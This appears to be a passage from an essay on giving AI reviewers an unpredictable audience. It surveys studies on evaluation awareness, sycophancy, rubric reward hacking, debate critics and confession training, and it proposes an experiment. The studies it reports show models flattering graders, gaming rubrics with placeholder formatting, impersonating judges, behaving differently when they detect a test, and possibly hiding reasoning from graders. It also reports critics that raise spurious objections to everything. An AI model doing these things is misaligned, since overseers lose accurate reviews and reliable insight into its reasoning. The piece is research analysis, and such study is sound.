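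*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) came closer to giving a model an audience whose views it doesn't know. Groups of four copies of GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. Some groups read that university researchers were observing, recording and evaluating them. Others read a version that didn't identify the observers, or one that replaced them with an automated auditing system. The remaining groups read either that nobody was watching or that they were writing for university researchers who would not observe or evaluate them. Each version ran 20 times, and none included the observers' or readers' views on consciousness.

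The main measure was variety of vocabulary, the number of different words divided by the total. It rose during every debate, by an average of 24.9 per cent with researchers watching, 20.6 per cent with nobody watching, and 17.7 per cent with readers who didn't evaluate. Only the difference between the highest and lowest of the five averages was statistically reliable, so the study doesn't establish that being watched makes a difference. Messages to the readers who didn't evaluate were slightly longer, at 1,239 characters compared with about 1,200.

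The two researchers also read the debates closely. When the models had read that they were under observation, they used more numbered lists and headings, but they defended the same positions and their arguments were no better. This fits the no-effect hypothesis, although a debate about consciousness has no answer key, so the study couldn't have detected a gain in accuracy.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo report that a second run gave the same results, but the agreement is surprisingly close. They repeated four versions, and the two runs' averages matched to one decimal place for three of them and differed by half a point for the fourth. Given how much the sessions varied, two independent runs of 20 should usually differ by one or two points. The close match needs some explanation before the repeat can count as separate support.

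### Telling a model to check

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) compares a neutral request with prompts that ask for more scrutiny. Lavinda, a chemistry teacher, wrote six versions of the laboratory results a student might report for making adipic acid, and asked ChatGPT to evaluate them. One version was sound, and each of the others contained a deliberate error, such as an impossible yield or the wrong melting point. After the first answer, Lavinda told ChatGPT that a teaching assistant had looked at the results and thought something was wrong. Then she asked for a line-by-line search for anything impossible or inconsistent.

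ChatGPT found three of the five errors after the neutral request. It had found all five after the remark about the teaching assistant, so the line-by-line search had none left to find. One of the errors it missed at first was a volume given as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT used the wrong figure in a calculation, reported a yield of 51.2 per cent and praised the product's purity. When it later noticed the wrong unit, it kept the same yield, although the correct one was about 55.5 per cent.

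The teaching assistant is a kind of audience, but his view is known. He thinks the results are wrong, and he was right in five of the six cases. A model that always agreed with him would have been right just as often, and all six replies began by conceding that he might have a point. With the sound results, ChatGPT kept its correct calculation, but its answer became less confident, and it later called the melting point "almost too good". One sound case can't show how often such doubts would lead to false alarms. Each conversation ran only once and in the same order, so the improvement could have come from the assistant's remark, the request to think again or the second attempt.

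Larger studies support the idea that a plain warning helps. Omar and colleagues, whose work Lavinda describes, added one invented detail to each of a set of medical cases and collected 5,400 answers from six models. Without a warning, the models repeated or elaborated on the detail in 50 to 82.7 per cent of answers. A prompt meant to prevent this made it less common but did not eliminate it.

An instruction seems to work best when it specifies what to check. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer, and most of the models attributed it to an adult. Lee then added a sentence asking the models to consider that writers adapt their style to their readers, as a student does for a teacher. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63 to 84 per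 cent, and another model reached the maximum. The three weakest models didn't improve detectably. When Lee said only that the answers came from a community-college biology final, the previously best model became significantly less accurate.

That last result is a warning for the manager, because merely mentioning a questioner might fail in the same way. The label was true, and a careful reader could have worked out from it that a teenager might be writing formally for a teacher, but on its own it made the results worse. It helped only when an instruction came with it. However, the study used only three texts, and Lee's instruction came close to explaining the trick. The audience was also the students' teacher, not anyone the models had to satisfy.

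Any sentence added to a prompt may change the answers for reasons unrelated to its meaning. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that politeness sometimes improved a model's performance and sometimes worsened it, and they couldn't predict which on a given question. Yagubyan reworded a judging prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in a quarter of the cases tested. So testing a single wording that mentions a questioner can't establish much, whatever the result.

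The existing studies slightly favour the instruction hypothesis, because the only gains in accuracy came from prompts that asked for checking or named something to consider. Nobody has fairly tested the evocation hypothesis.

### An experiment that could tell the hypotheses apart

An experiment on models that review suppliers' bids could take most of its design from the 1989 experiment on students, using the same four audiences and two orders.

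One prompt would say that a program will record the verdict and that nobody will read or discuss it. Another would say that a purchasing director will ask the model to justify its verdict, without mentioning her opinion. Two more would add that she favors the bid or that she opposes it. These are the original four audiences. The experiment also needs a fifth prompt that mentions no reader and only tells the model to look for objections before it settles on a verdict. Without it, an improvement when the director's opinion is unknown would fit the evocation and instruction hypotheses equally well. All the prompts should be about the same length, padded where necessary with neutral details such as the director's office hours, and each should have at least three wordings.

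In the reasoning-first order, the model would write 300 words of notes and then give its verdict, with a probability that the bid contains a serious fault. In the verdict-first order, it would give a verdict, write the notes and then give a final verdict. As in 1989, the prompt would say that the reader won't see the notes. Many current models reason privately before they write anything, so even their first verdict would follow some reasoning. The experimenter should choose models whose private reasoning can be turned off, or at least limit it equally in every condition and record how much each model used.

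Holding the length of the reasoning equal tests whether the audience improves the thinking itself. But people who expect questions also think for longer, and a fixed length prevents the model from doing the same. The experiment should therefore have a second part with no limit on length. If the unknown director helps only there, the manager can get the same benefit by giving the model a larger reasoning budget instead of inventing a director.

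How the model uses its notes matters as well as when it writes them. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models choose between two summaries with false labels about who had written them, then revealed the true labels. In most of the tests the same model had written both summaries, so the labels should have made no difference. Judges who gave a verdict with a brief explanation changed it after the reveal in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. When they reasoned through set criteria before deciding, they changed it in 76 to 82 per cent. The figure fell to between 5 and 22 per cent when they first wrote notes quoting the text, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them. Some of that stability comes from the procedure, because notes that a judge can't edit won't change when the labels do. But the result suggests that the reasoning-first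 order should require the model to quote the bid and base its verdict on the quotations.

For the bids, the experimenter could use matched pairs, as Lavinda did. Each sound bid would have a copy with one planted fault, such as prices that don't add up or an expired certificate. Each bid would also come in a plain version and a version padded with awards, client logos and a history of the firm. People not otherwise involved in the study would confirm that the padding is irrelevant to the fault.

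Planted faults are not ideal for studying the dilution effect, because a reviewer who has noticed an expired certificate has little reason to let an award outweigh it. A second set of files could describe simulated suppliers. The experimenter would write a formula that sets each supplier's chance of delivering late based on two facts, such as its past record and current workload, and add other details at random. The experimenter would then know the exact probability for each supplier and know that the other details were irrelevant. Unlike the experiment with Robert's grades, this design would show whether irrelevant details make the forecasts less accurate.

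### What each hypothesis predicts

Accuracy alone would be a misleading score. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are right. If nine bids in ten are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time but never catches a fault. The experimenter should therefore record what share of faulty bids and what share of sound bids the model rejects, and look at the gap between them.

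The table sets out what each hypothesis predicts when the length of the reasoning is equal.

| Comparison | Evocation | Instruction | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown reader against no reader, reasoning first | Larger gap | Larger gap | Same gap |
| Unknown reader against no reader, verdict first | Model corrects fewer of its wrong first verdicts | Model corrects more of them | Same number of corrections |
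| Unknown reader against the instruction to look for objections, verdict first | Fewer corrections | No more corrections | No more corrections |
| Pull toward a reader's known view | Stronger when reasoning comes first | No particular order | No particular order |
| Effect of padding with an unknown reader | More dilution than with no reader | As much dilution as with the instruction | As much dilution as with no reader |

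The verdict-first order is the best test because the evocation and instruction hypotheses predict opposite results for it. A model that has learned how people defend themselves should use its notes to justify its first verdict, which a model that treats the questioner as a reminder to check has no reason to do. Conformity to a known view is also informative, because reasoning first went with more conformity among the students but less among the models that Soffer and colleagues tested. If the new models behaved like the students, that would be hard to explain as a response to an instruction.

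Sycophancy is compatible with all three hypotheses. Even if an unknown reader has no effect, a reader who wants approval may change the verdicts, as the partner's opinion changed estimates in Wang's experiment.

The model might also guess that a reader with no stated opinion is a sceptic, as Turner's auditors seem to have done. It would then reject more bids of both kinds. A formula that Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, use to analyse panels of AI judges helps to separate this from better judgment. Leaving out random error, it is

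log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a q* + *b* + *d* + *k*

Here *p* is the probability that a judge gives to a particular verdict, and *q* is how strongly the evidence points to that verdict. Ba and colleagues estimate *q* from the whole panel. The number *a* is how closely the judge follows the evidence, and *b* is the judge's general leaning. A changed prompt has an effect *d* on all the judges and an effect *k* on this one in particular.

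In the proposed experiment the answers are known, so *q* can be 1 for a faulty bid and −1 for a sound one. If *a* is 1 and the other terms are 0, the model rejects 73 per cent of faulty bids and 27 per cent of sound ones. If the unknown reader makes it more suspicious and *d* rises to 0.5, it rejects 82 per cent of faulty bids but also 38 per cent of sound ones. If the reader instead makes it more discerning and *a* rises to 1.5, it rejects 82 per cent of faulty bids but only 18 per cent of sound ones. A manager who counted only the faulty bids it rejected couldn't tell which change had occurred. Ba and colleagues keep *a* the same for every prompt, so the experimenter would have to let it vary between prompts.

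If two prompts lead to different verdicts on a fifth of the bids, the experiment would need about 630 bids for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy. With 320 matched pairs of bids, two versions of each file, five prompts, two orders and three wordings, each model would give 38,400 final verdicts. That is about twice the number in Gupta and colleagues' study, but developers can run the experiment automatically. Yagubyan found that it took 11 repeats on average to recover a judge's usual verdict on a single item, but an experiment that compares averages gains more from new bids and new wordings than from repeats of the same prompt.

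Current models have probably learnt about Tetlock's experiments in training, so a model might produce the expected pattern because it recognises the set-up. Using bids instead of capital punishment makes the set-up harder to recognise. The known answers also provide some protection, because a model that imitates a self-critical style from a description of the research still has to read the file to find an expired certificate. The experimenter should question the model after each final verdict so that the prompts that promise a conversation are true, which would take one more message per review.

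## Can training give an AI reviewer an audience it cannot predict?

A prompt affects only the current review, so a lasting change has to come from training, where a grader supplies the rewards. A grader that scores every review the same way is much like the boss who wants the supplier's bid approved. Nobody tells the model what the grader favors, but after enough rounds its reviews suit the grader, whether or not the grader is right.

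### A fixed grader works like a known audience

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then acts as the grader. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of each possible answer is proportional to

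(old probability) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how hard the training pushes. Suppose that a model goes along with a manager's mistaken praise of a bid one time in five, so that the odds of agreeing are 1 to 4. If the grader gives agreeing reviews half a point more than correcting ones, and β is 2, the odds are multiplied by about 2.7 and the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. If the grader prefers corrections by the same margin, agreement falls to about 8 per cent.

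Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models favour sycophancy, using factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies got the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. In a second test, a model wrote several replies to each question and the reward model picked the best. Where the reward model favoured agreement, sycophancy rose with the number of replies it could choose from, and elsewhere it fell. Rewarding approval therefore does not always increase flattery, but it did on a large minority of these questions.

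The lean probably comes from the people who compare the answers. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in all five of the leading assistants they tested. Human raters in that study tended to favor answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because she may believe the mistake in her question. If they are right, a manager who already has an opinion of the bids would be a poor grader, however well she knows the suppliers.

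They also propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a user's false belief. That requires a reliable way to detect agreement, and a model under training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Developers could instead leave the manager's opinion out of every training prompt. The grader would still have preferences, such as for long reviews or tidy headings, and the model could learn those even if no prompt included an opinion about a bid.

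### What unpredictable graders teach

People who don't know what their audience thinks tend to look for objections. A developer might hope to reproduce this in an AI reviewer by picking a grader at random for each review.

Suppose a piece of work deserves 5 out of 10, and the model's penalty is the square of the difference between its score and the one the grader would give. With a single grader who would give 8, the model loses 9 points for giving 5, 1 point for giving 7 and nothing for giving 8, so training makes 8 more probable. The table compares this grader with two groups of graders from which the developer draws at random.

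| Graders' scores | Score the model learns | Average penalty for that score | Average penalty for saying 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| 8, 7 and 6 | 7 | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| 7, 5 and 3 | 5 | 2.67 | 2.67 |

For any group of graders, the average penalty for a score *s* is

(*s* − *m*)² + *v*

where *m* is the average of the graders' scores and *v* is their variance, which measures how much they disagree. The model can't affect *v*, so its best score is always *m*. It learns the right answer only if the graders' errors cancel. The graders who teach 5 also leave the model with the largest penalty, so a developer who judged graders by how well the trained model pleased them would choose the one who says 8.

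A human reviewer who expects questions from an unknown person has to think about the file, because the questions will be about it. Random grading gives a model the same reason to think only if the scores depend on the work. If the graders' scores average 6 whatever the quality of the bid, the model does best by always answering 6 and gains nothing by reading the bid.

Choosing a grader at random helps against a trick that works on only one grader. Suppose a flattering opening paragraph earns 3 extra points from one grader in three and nothing from the others. A model always scored by that grader gains 3 points, while a model scored by a random grader gains 1 on average, and might lose more than that if the paragraph takes up space that the other graders wanted for evidence. But if all three graders like flattery, choosing one at random doesn't help. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting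 Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true quality plus a bias plus random noise. Averaging over many judges removes the noise and shrinks the biases specific to one judge, but any bias they share stays in the reward.

An experiment with a varied audience shows how large the shared part can be. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models on the approval of 20 simulated people with different biographies. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Each simulated person chose between two versions, and training used the majority's choice. Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons between a trained model and its original. The share of one model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, and the share of its posts that contained disinformation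 rose from 1.66 to as much as 4.79 per cent. Disinformation became less common in the other model's posts.

Most of these rates are low, and the models were small. Still, variety did not protect the audience from false claims, and the design suggests why. The same language model played all 20 people. They saw only the pitches, not the product descriptions, so they could not recognise a false claim and mark it down.

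### Changing the rubric and holding back a judge

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tested random grading on models that answered medical and scientific questions. A language model graded each answer by marking the criteria in a rubric as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge that had no effect on the rewards also checked the answers. With a fixed rubric on the medical questions, the grader's score rose to 72 per cent, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then declined. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, a format that can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" on every question.

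Yang and colleagues then left out a random part of each rubric at every step, using the same shortened rubric for all the answers to one question so that their scores stayed comparable. With about half of the criteria missing, the largest model's average score from the stronger judge late in training was 30.1 per cent on the medical questions, compared with 28.2 under the full rubric, and 57.4 on the scientific ones, compared with 50.4. But the model's best scores were about the same with and without the omissions. On the scientific questions its score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 under the full rubric, so the omissions reduced the gaming but did not end it. Each condition had only one run, and the smallest model did not improve on medical questions with the same omissions.

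Yang and colleagues' mathematics agrees with the worked example. On average, leaving out criteria at random only rescales the differences between answers, and the training algorithm cancels that rescaling. The remaining effect is noise, which is largest when an answer's advantage depends on a single criterion. They suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks aimed at one criterion, but they call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

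The training judge's errors were also almost all too generous. It often marked criteria as met that the stronger judge marked as unmet, but it made the opposite mistake on at most 3.1 per cent of criteria. Changing the criteria can't correct a judge that is too generous about most of them, just as drawing at random from graders who give 8, 7 and 6 can't teach a score of 5. *RubricArmor* (2026) adds that omitting criteria doesn't repair defects in the rubric itself, and proposes fixing them before training starts.

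The stronger judge in this experiment was a held-out grader, which scores the work but never rewards the model. A widening gap between its scores and the training grader's is therefore a good sign that the model is gaming the training grader. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three leading models from different developers as the held-out grader and relied on their unanimous verdicts. Each panel member agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tasks.

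A held-out judge gives only limited protection. In a controlled study, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write adversarial text that also did well on commonly used benchmarks, even with a judge as strong as GPT-4.1. A held-out judge can therefore reward a trick that the model learned against a different judge. A weak judge may also miss the flaw it is meant to detect. In Chang and Geng (2026), *RAudit*, GPT-4o judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet to be discerning about criticism, while the stronger GPT-5.2 found it deeply sycophantic on the same answers.

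Developers also need to know whether a grader is accurate before they use it. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared five candidate graders with reference judgments of 40 medical answers. The best had an average correlation of 0.714 with the reference, so it accounted for about half of the variation in the reference judgments. Even a perfect correlation would not show that a grader's scores are right on average. A grader that scores every bid 3 points too high would have a perfect correlation, but it would teach a reviewer to say 8 when a bid deserves 5.

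### Rewarding criticism that a check confirms

A model can learn to sound careful. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that during training with a rubric, a model increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria even when they lacked the requested explanation, and that the judge could reward these claims. The scores fell when a judge regraded the answers after being told to give no credit for such claims and to quote supporting text. An AI reviewer might similarly learn to write that it has verified every certificate in the bid when it has not.

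One remedy is to reward a reviewer only for faults that an external check confirms. In *RLAC* (2025), a critic looks for a way in which a piece of generated work might fail, an external check tests whether it does, and the critic and the generator train together on the result. On a programming task, the generator passed the tests 93.3 per cent of the time with this critic and 92.1 per cent with a critic that never changed, a small gain. The unchanging critic in effect became a known audience, because its test cases became minor variations of earlier ones and the generator escaped them by simplifying its programs without fixing the faults.

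The reward also has to discourage false alarms. Suppose that a reviewer earns 1 point for a fault that the check confirms and loses *c* points for one that it doesn't. If the reviewer thinks that a suspected fault has probability *p* of being real, reporting it pays only if

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

With *c* at 0, the reviewer does best by reporting every suspicion. With *c* at 1, it should report a fault only if the fault is more likely than not to be real, and with *c* at 3, only if the probability is above 75 per cent. The manager would choose *c* by comparing the harm from a missed fault with the harm from losing an hour to a false one.

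This scheme depends on the check, and a model's own opinion is a poor substitute for it. *RLVP* (2026) used a copy of the trained model as its critic. The critic detected every violation that a fixed rule detected, but the model learned nothing when the critic supplied the reward, while the rule worked in all three runs. The paper attributes this to the critic's false-positive rate of about 6 per cent. A reviewer may therefore be good enough to find faults for a human to look at but too unreliable to train another model.

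### Debate before a judge

Many questions about a bid have no such check. In a debate, two models argue before a judge, who may be less capable than either, in the hope that each will point out what the judge would have missed in the other's argument. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with mathematics problems. One model acted as both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. A weaker model judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the remaining share. The rewards did not depend on the correct answers, so the experimenters could use those answers to check the effects of the training.

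Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and it began to insert commentary that impersonated the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, such commentary appeared in about nine answers in ten. With a critic, the judge stayed about as accurate as before and the solver's accuracy held up after its peak. The solver peaked at 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 without one and 77.3 when the reward came from the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

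A changing critic seems to have been part of the reason. In preliminary experiments, a critic that did not train alongside the solver gave results no better than having no critic. The changing critic is the closest these experiments come to an audience that a model can't satisfy by learning one fixed set of preferences.

For an AI reviewer, however, the critic's behavior matters most, and it is less encouraging. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, because conceding earned no reward. Even when prompted to confirm correct solutions and raise only material flaws, by the end it behaved exactly like a critic prompted to attack. Any audience that a developer describes in a prompt is likely to lose its influence in the same way if training rewards different behavior. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at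 length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. They add that this also keeps it from explaining subtle errors properly. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

So debate may train good authors, but a critic that attacks everything is not a good reviewer. Kenton and colleagues also trained the critic using the true answers. It learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but it learned only slowly when rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

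Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate improved the judge's verdicts on programming and logic problems only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. Debates with several judges might make the audience harder to predict, but researchers have hardly tested them, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

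### Grading admissions separately

People who have committed to a position tend to defend it, and a single score gives a model a similar incentive. If the grader rewards confident reviews, the model loses points by admitting that it never checked the supplier's references. Some developers therefore have the model write a separate admission of faults after its main answer, and reward that admission for honesty regardless of the answer's score. The model then has no reason to hide a fault to protect that score.

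According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), this approach misses few cases of misbehavior. The paper also describes a 2025 method by Li and colleagues, who trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions and found that the models then also admitted to hidden objectives in tests designed to reveal them. Both methods train the parameters the model uses for its ordinary work, so they might make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this risk by putting the honest reporter into a small set of added parameters, which developers switch off while the model does its main task.

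Because of that separation, the added parameters can't affect the review, which is a drawback for a manager who wants better reviews. They can reveal that the model skipped the references but can't make it check them. Training on admissions also needs a grader who knows whether each admission is true. A developer can arrange that by planting a fault in the bid, but checking a vague admission such as "I may have been too generous about their finances" would be much harder.

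### Scoring against known outcomes

A reviewer doesn't need an audience when the right answer is available. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to review the work of programming agents by reading the record of what an agent did and predicting whether its program passes the tests. The reward is +1 if the prediction matches the test results and −1 if it doesn't. Because this reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, the model can't raise it through flattery.

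The model can still avoid thinking by approving everything, which earns 0.8 on average if nine programs in ten pass. In early experiments, *StepWiser* (2025) trained a judge of reasoning steps that could score well on unbalanced examples by calling most steps correct. *Critique to Verify* (2025) reports a reviewer that came to call almost everything false. *StepWiser* solved the problem by balancing its examples. Under the *SWE-Critix* rule, balanced examples reduce the average reward for a constant answer from 0.8 to 0.

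*ExecuCritic* (2026) goes further by requiring its critic to predict whether a program runs correctly, score a working program above a failing one by a set margin, and name the kind of failure, such as a timeout or a syntax error. A reviewer that must say what is wrong can't succeed just by guessing the right verdict. For the supplier's bid, this would mean rewarding the model for naming the expired certificate as well as for rejecting the bid.

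Training on known outcomes also has drawbacks. Kenton and colleagues found a much larger gap between performance on training problems and on new ones when the reward came from correct answers than when it came from a judge, and they don't know why. Accuracy on new problems was still highest with correct answers. For many reviews, the outcome also arrives late and depends partly on luck. A good supplier may deliver late because of a flood, so a developer would need many past contracts for the luck to average out. Forecasters judged by results need many questions for the same reason.

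### Guessing the grader and playing safe

A grader is no longer unpredictable if the model can work out who is grading. Suppose the prompt contains clues that identify the graders who say 7, 5 and 3. The model can then learn to say 7 to the lenient one and 3 to the harsh one, and the errors no longer cancel. A developer can prevent the simplest version of this by choosing the grader after the model has written its review. But the subject of the file may also be a clue, for example if engineering bids always go to the lenient grader, so the choice must also be independent of the file.

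It is harder to hide from a model that it is being graded. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run. A single run can't show how common this is. But a reviewer that recognises tests could be careful in training and careless on real bids, and its training scores would not reveal the difference. Developers can train it on files that look like real ones and check a random sample of real reviews afterwards. This makes the difference smaller and easier to detect, though a model may still notice cues they did not think of.

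Models may also hedge, because the squared penalty encourages it even when the graders are perfect. If a bid is equally likely to deserve 9 or 1, a model that says 5 has a penalty of 16 either way, while a model that says 9 has a penalty of 0 or 64, which averages 32. The model does better by saying 5, but a manager who reads that score will think the bid is mediocre, when it is either excellent or terrible. Tetlock and colleagues similarly worried that people with an unknown audience would give scores near the middle of the scale.

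A better question on the review form solves part of this problem. If the form asks for the probability that the bid contains a serious fault, and the developer scores the answer as the forecasting tournament scored its forecasters, 50 per cent is the honest answer for a reviewer who can't tell. Training still rewards the model for reading on, because evidence that moves its answer toward 0 or 100 will improve its average score. The new question does not help if the graders hedge, because a model whose graders give 4 to terrible bids and 6 to excellent ones will learn to do the same.

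### Should the grader read the model's reasoning?

All these methods reward the model's final output. A developer who wants careful thinking might prefer to grade the reasoning that comes before it, as organisations do when they hold people accountable for process. But graders can reward only reasoning that looks careful to them. If a model writes "the boss will like this" in its private notes and the grader marks that down, training may teach the model to leave out the sentence while still writing the flattering review. Developers would then lose a good way to find out why the model gave its verdict.

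Chang and Geng show that honest notes can help an auditor catch a model's errors. They gave models arithmetic problems along with a confident wrong hint from the user. An auditor that did not know the right answers then checked only whether the reasoning supported the conclusion. Models often worked out the right answer and then replaced it with the user's wrong one. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 96.2 to 90.2 per cent with the hint and recovered to 96.6 after the audit. If earlier training had rewarded notes that always matched the conclusion, the auditor might have found no mismatch.

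For this reason, some developers hide a model's reasoning from the grader. In the debate experiment, neither the judge nor the opponent saw a player's private reasoning, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see its models' reasoning. This removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good, but training still affects the reasoning because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the review. El and Zou's simulated audience saw only the finished messages, but training also reinforced the reasoning that had led to the winning ones. A model rewarded for reviews that please a grader may well learn to use its private reasoning to plan how to please the grader.

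Examples of good reasoning may still be useful. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, judges that reasoned before scoring were effective only if they had been trained with access to a stronger judge's reasoning. A developer could show a model how a careful reviewer thinks and then score only its verdicts, so that training does not reward the appearance of careful thought. People could still read the reasoning to check on the reviewer, as long as their findings are not used as rewards.
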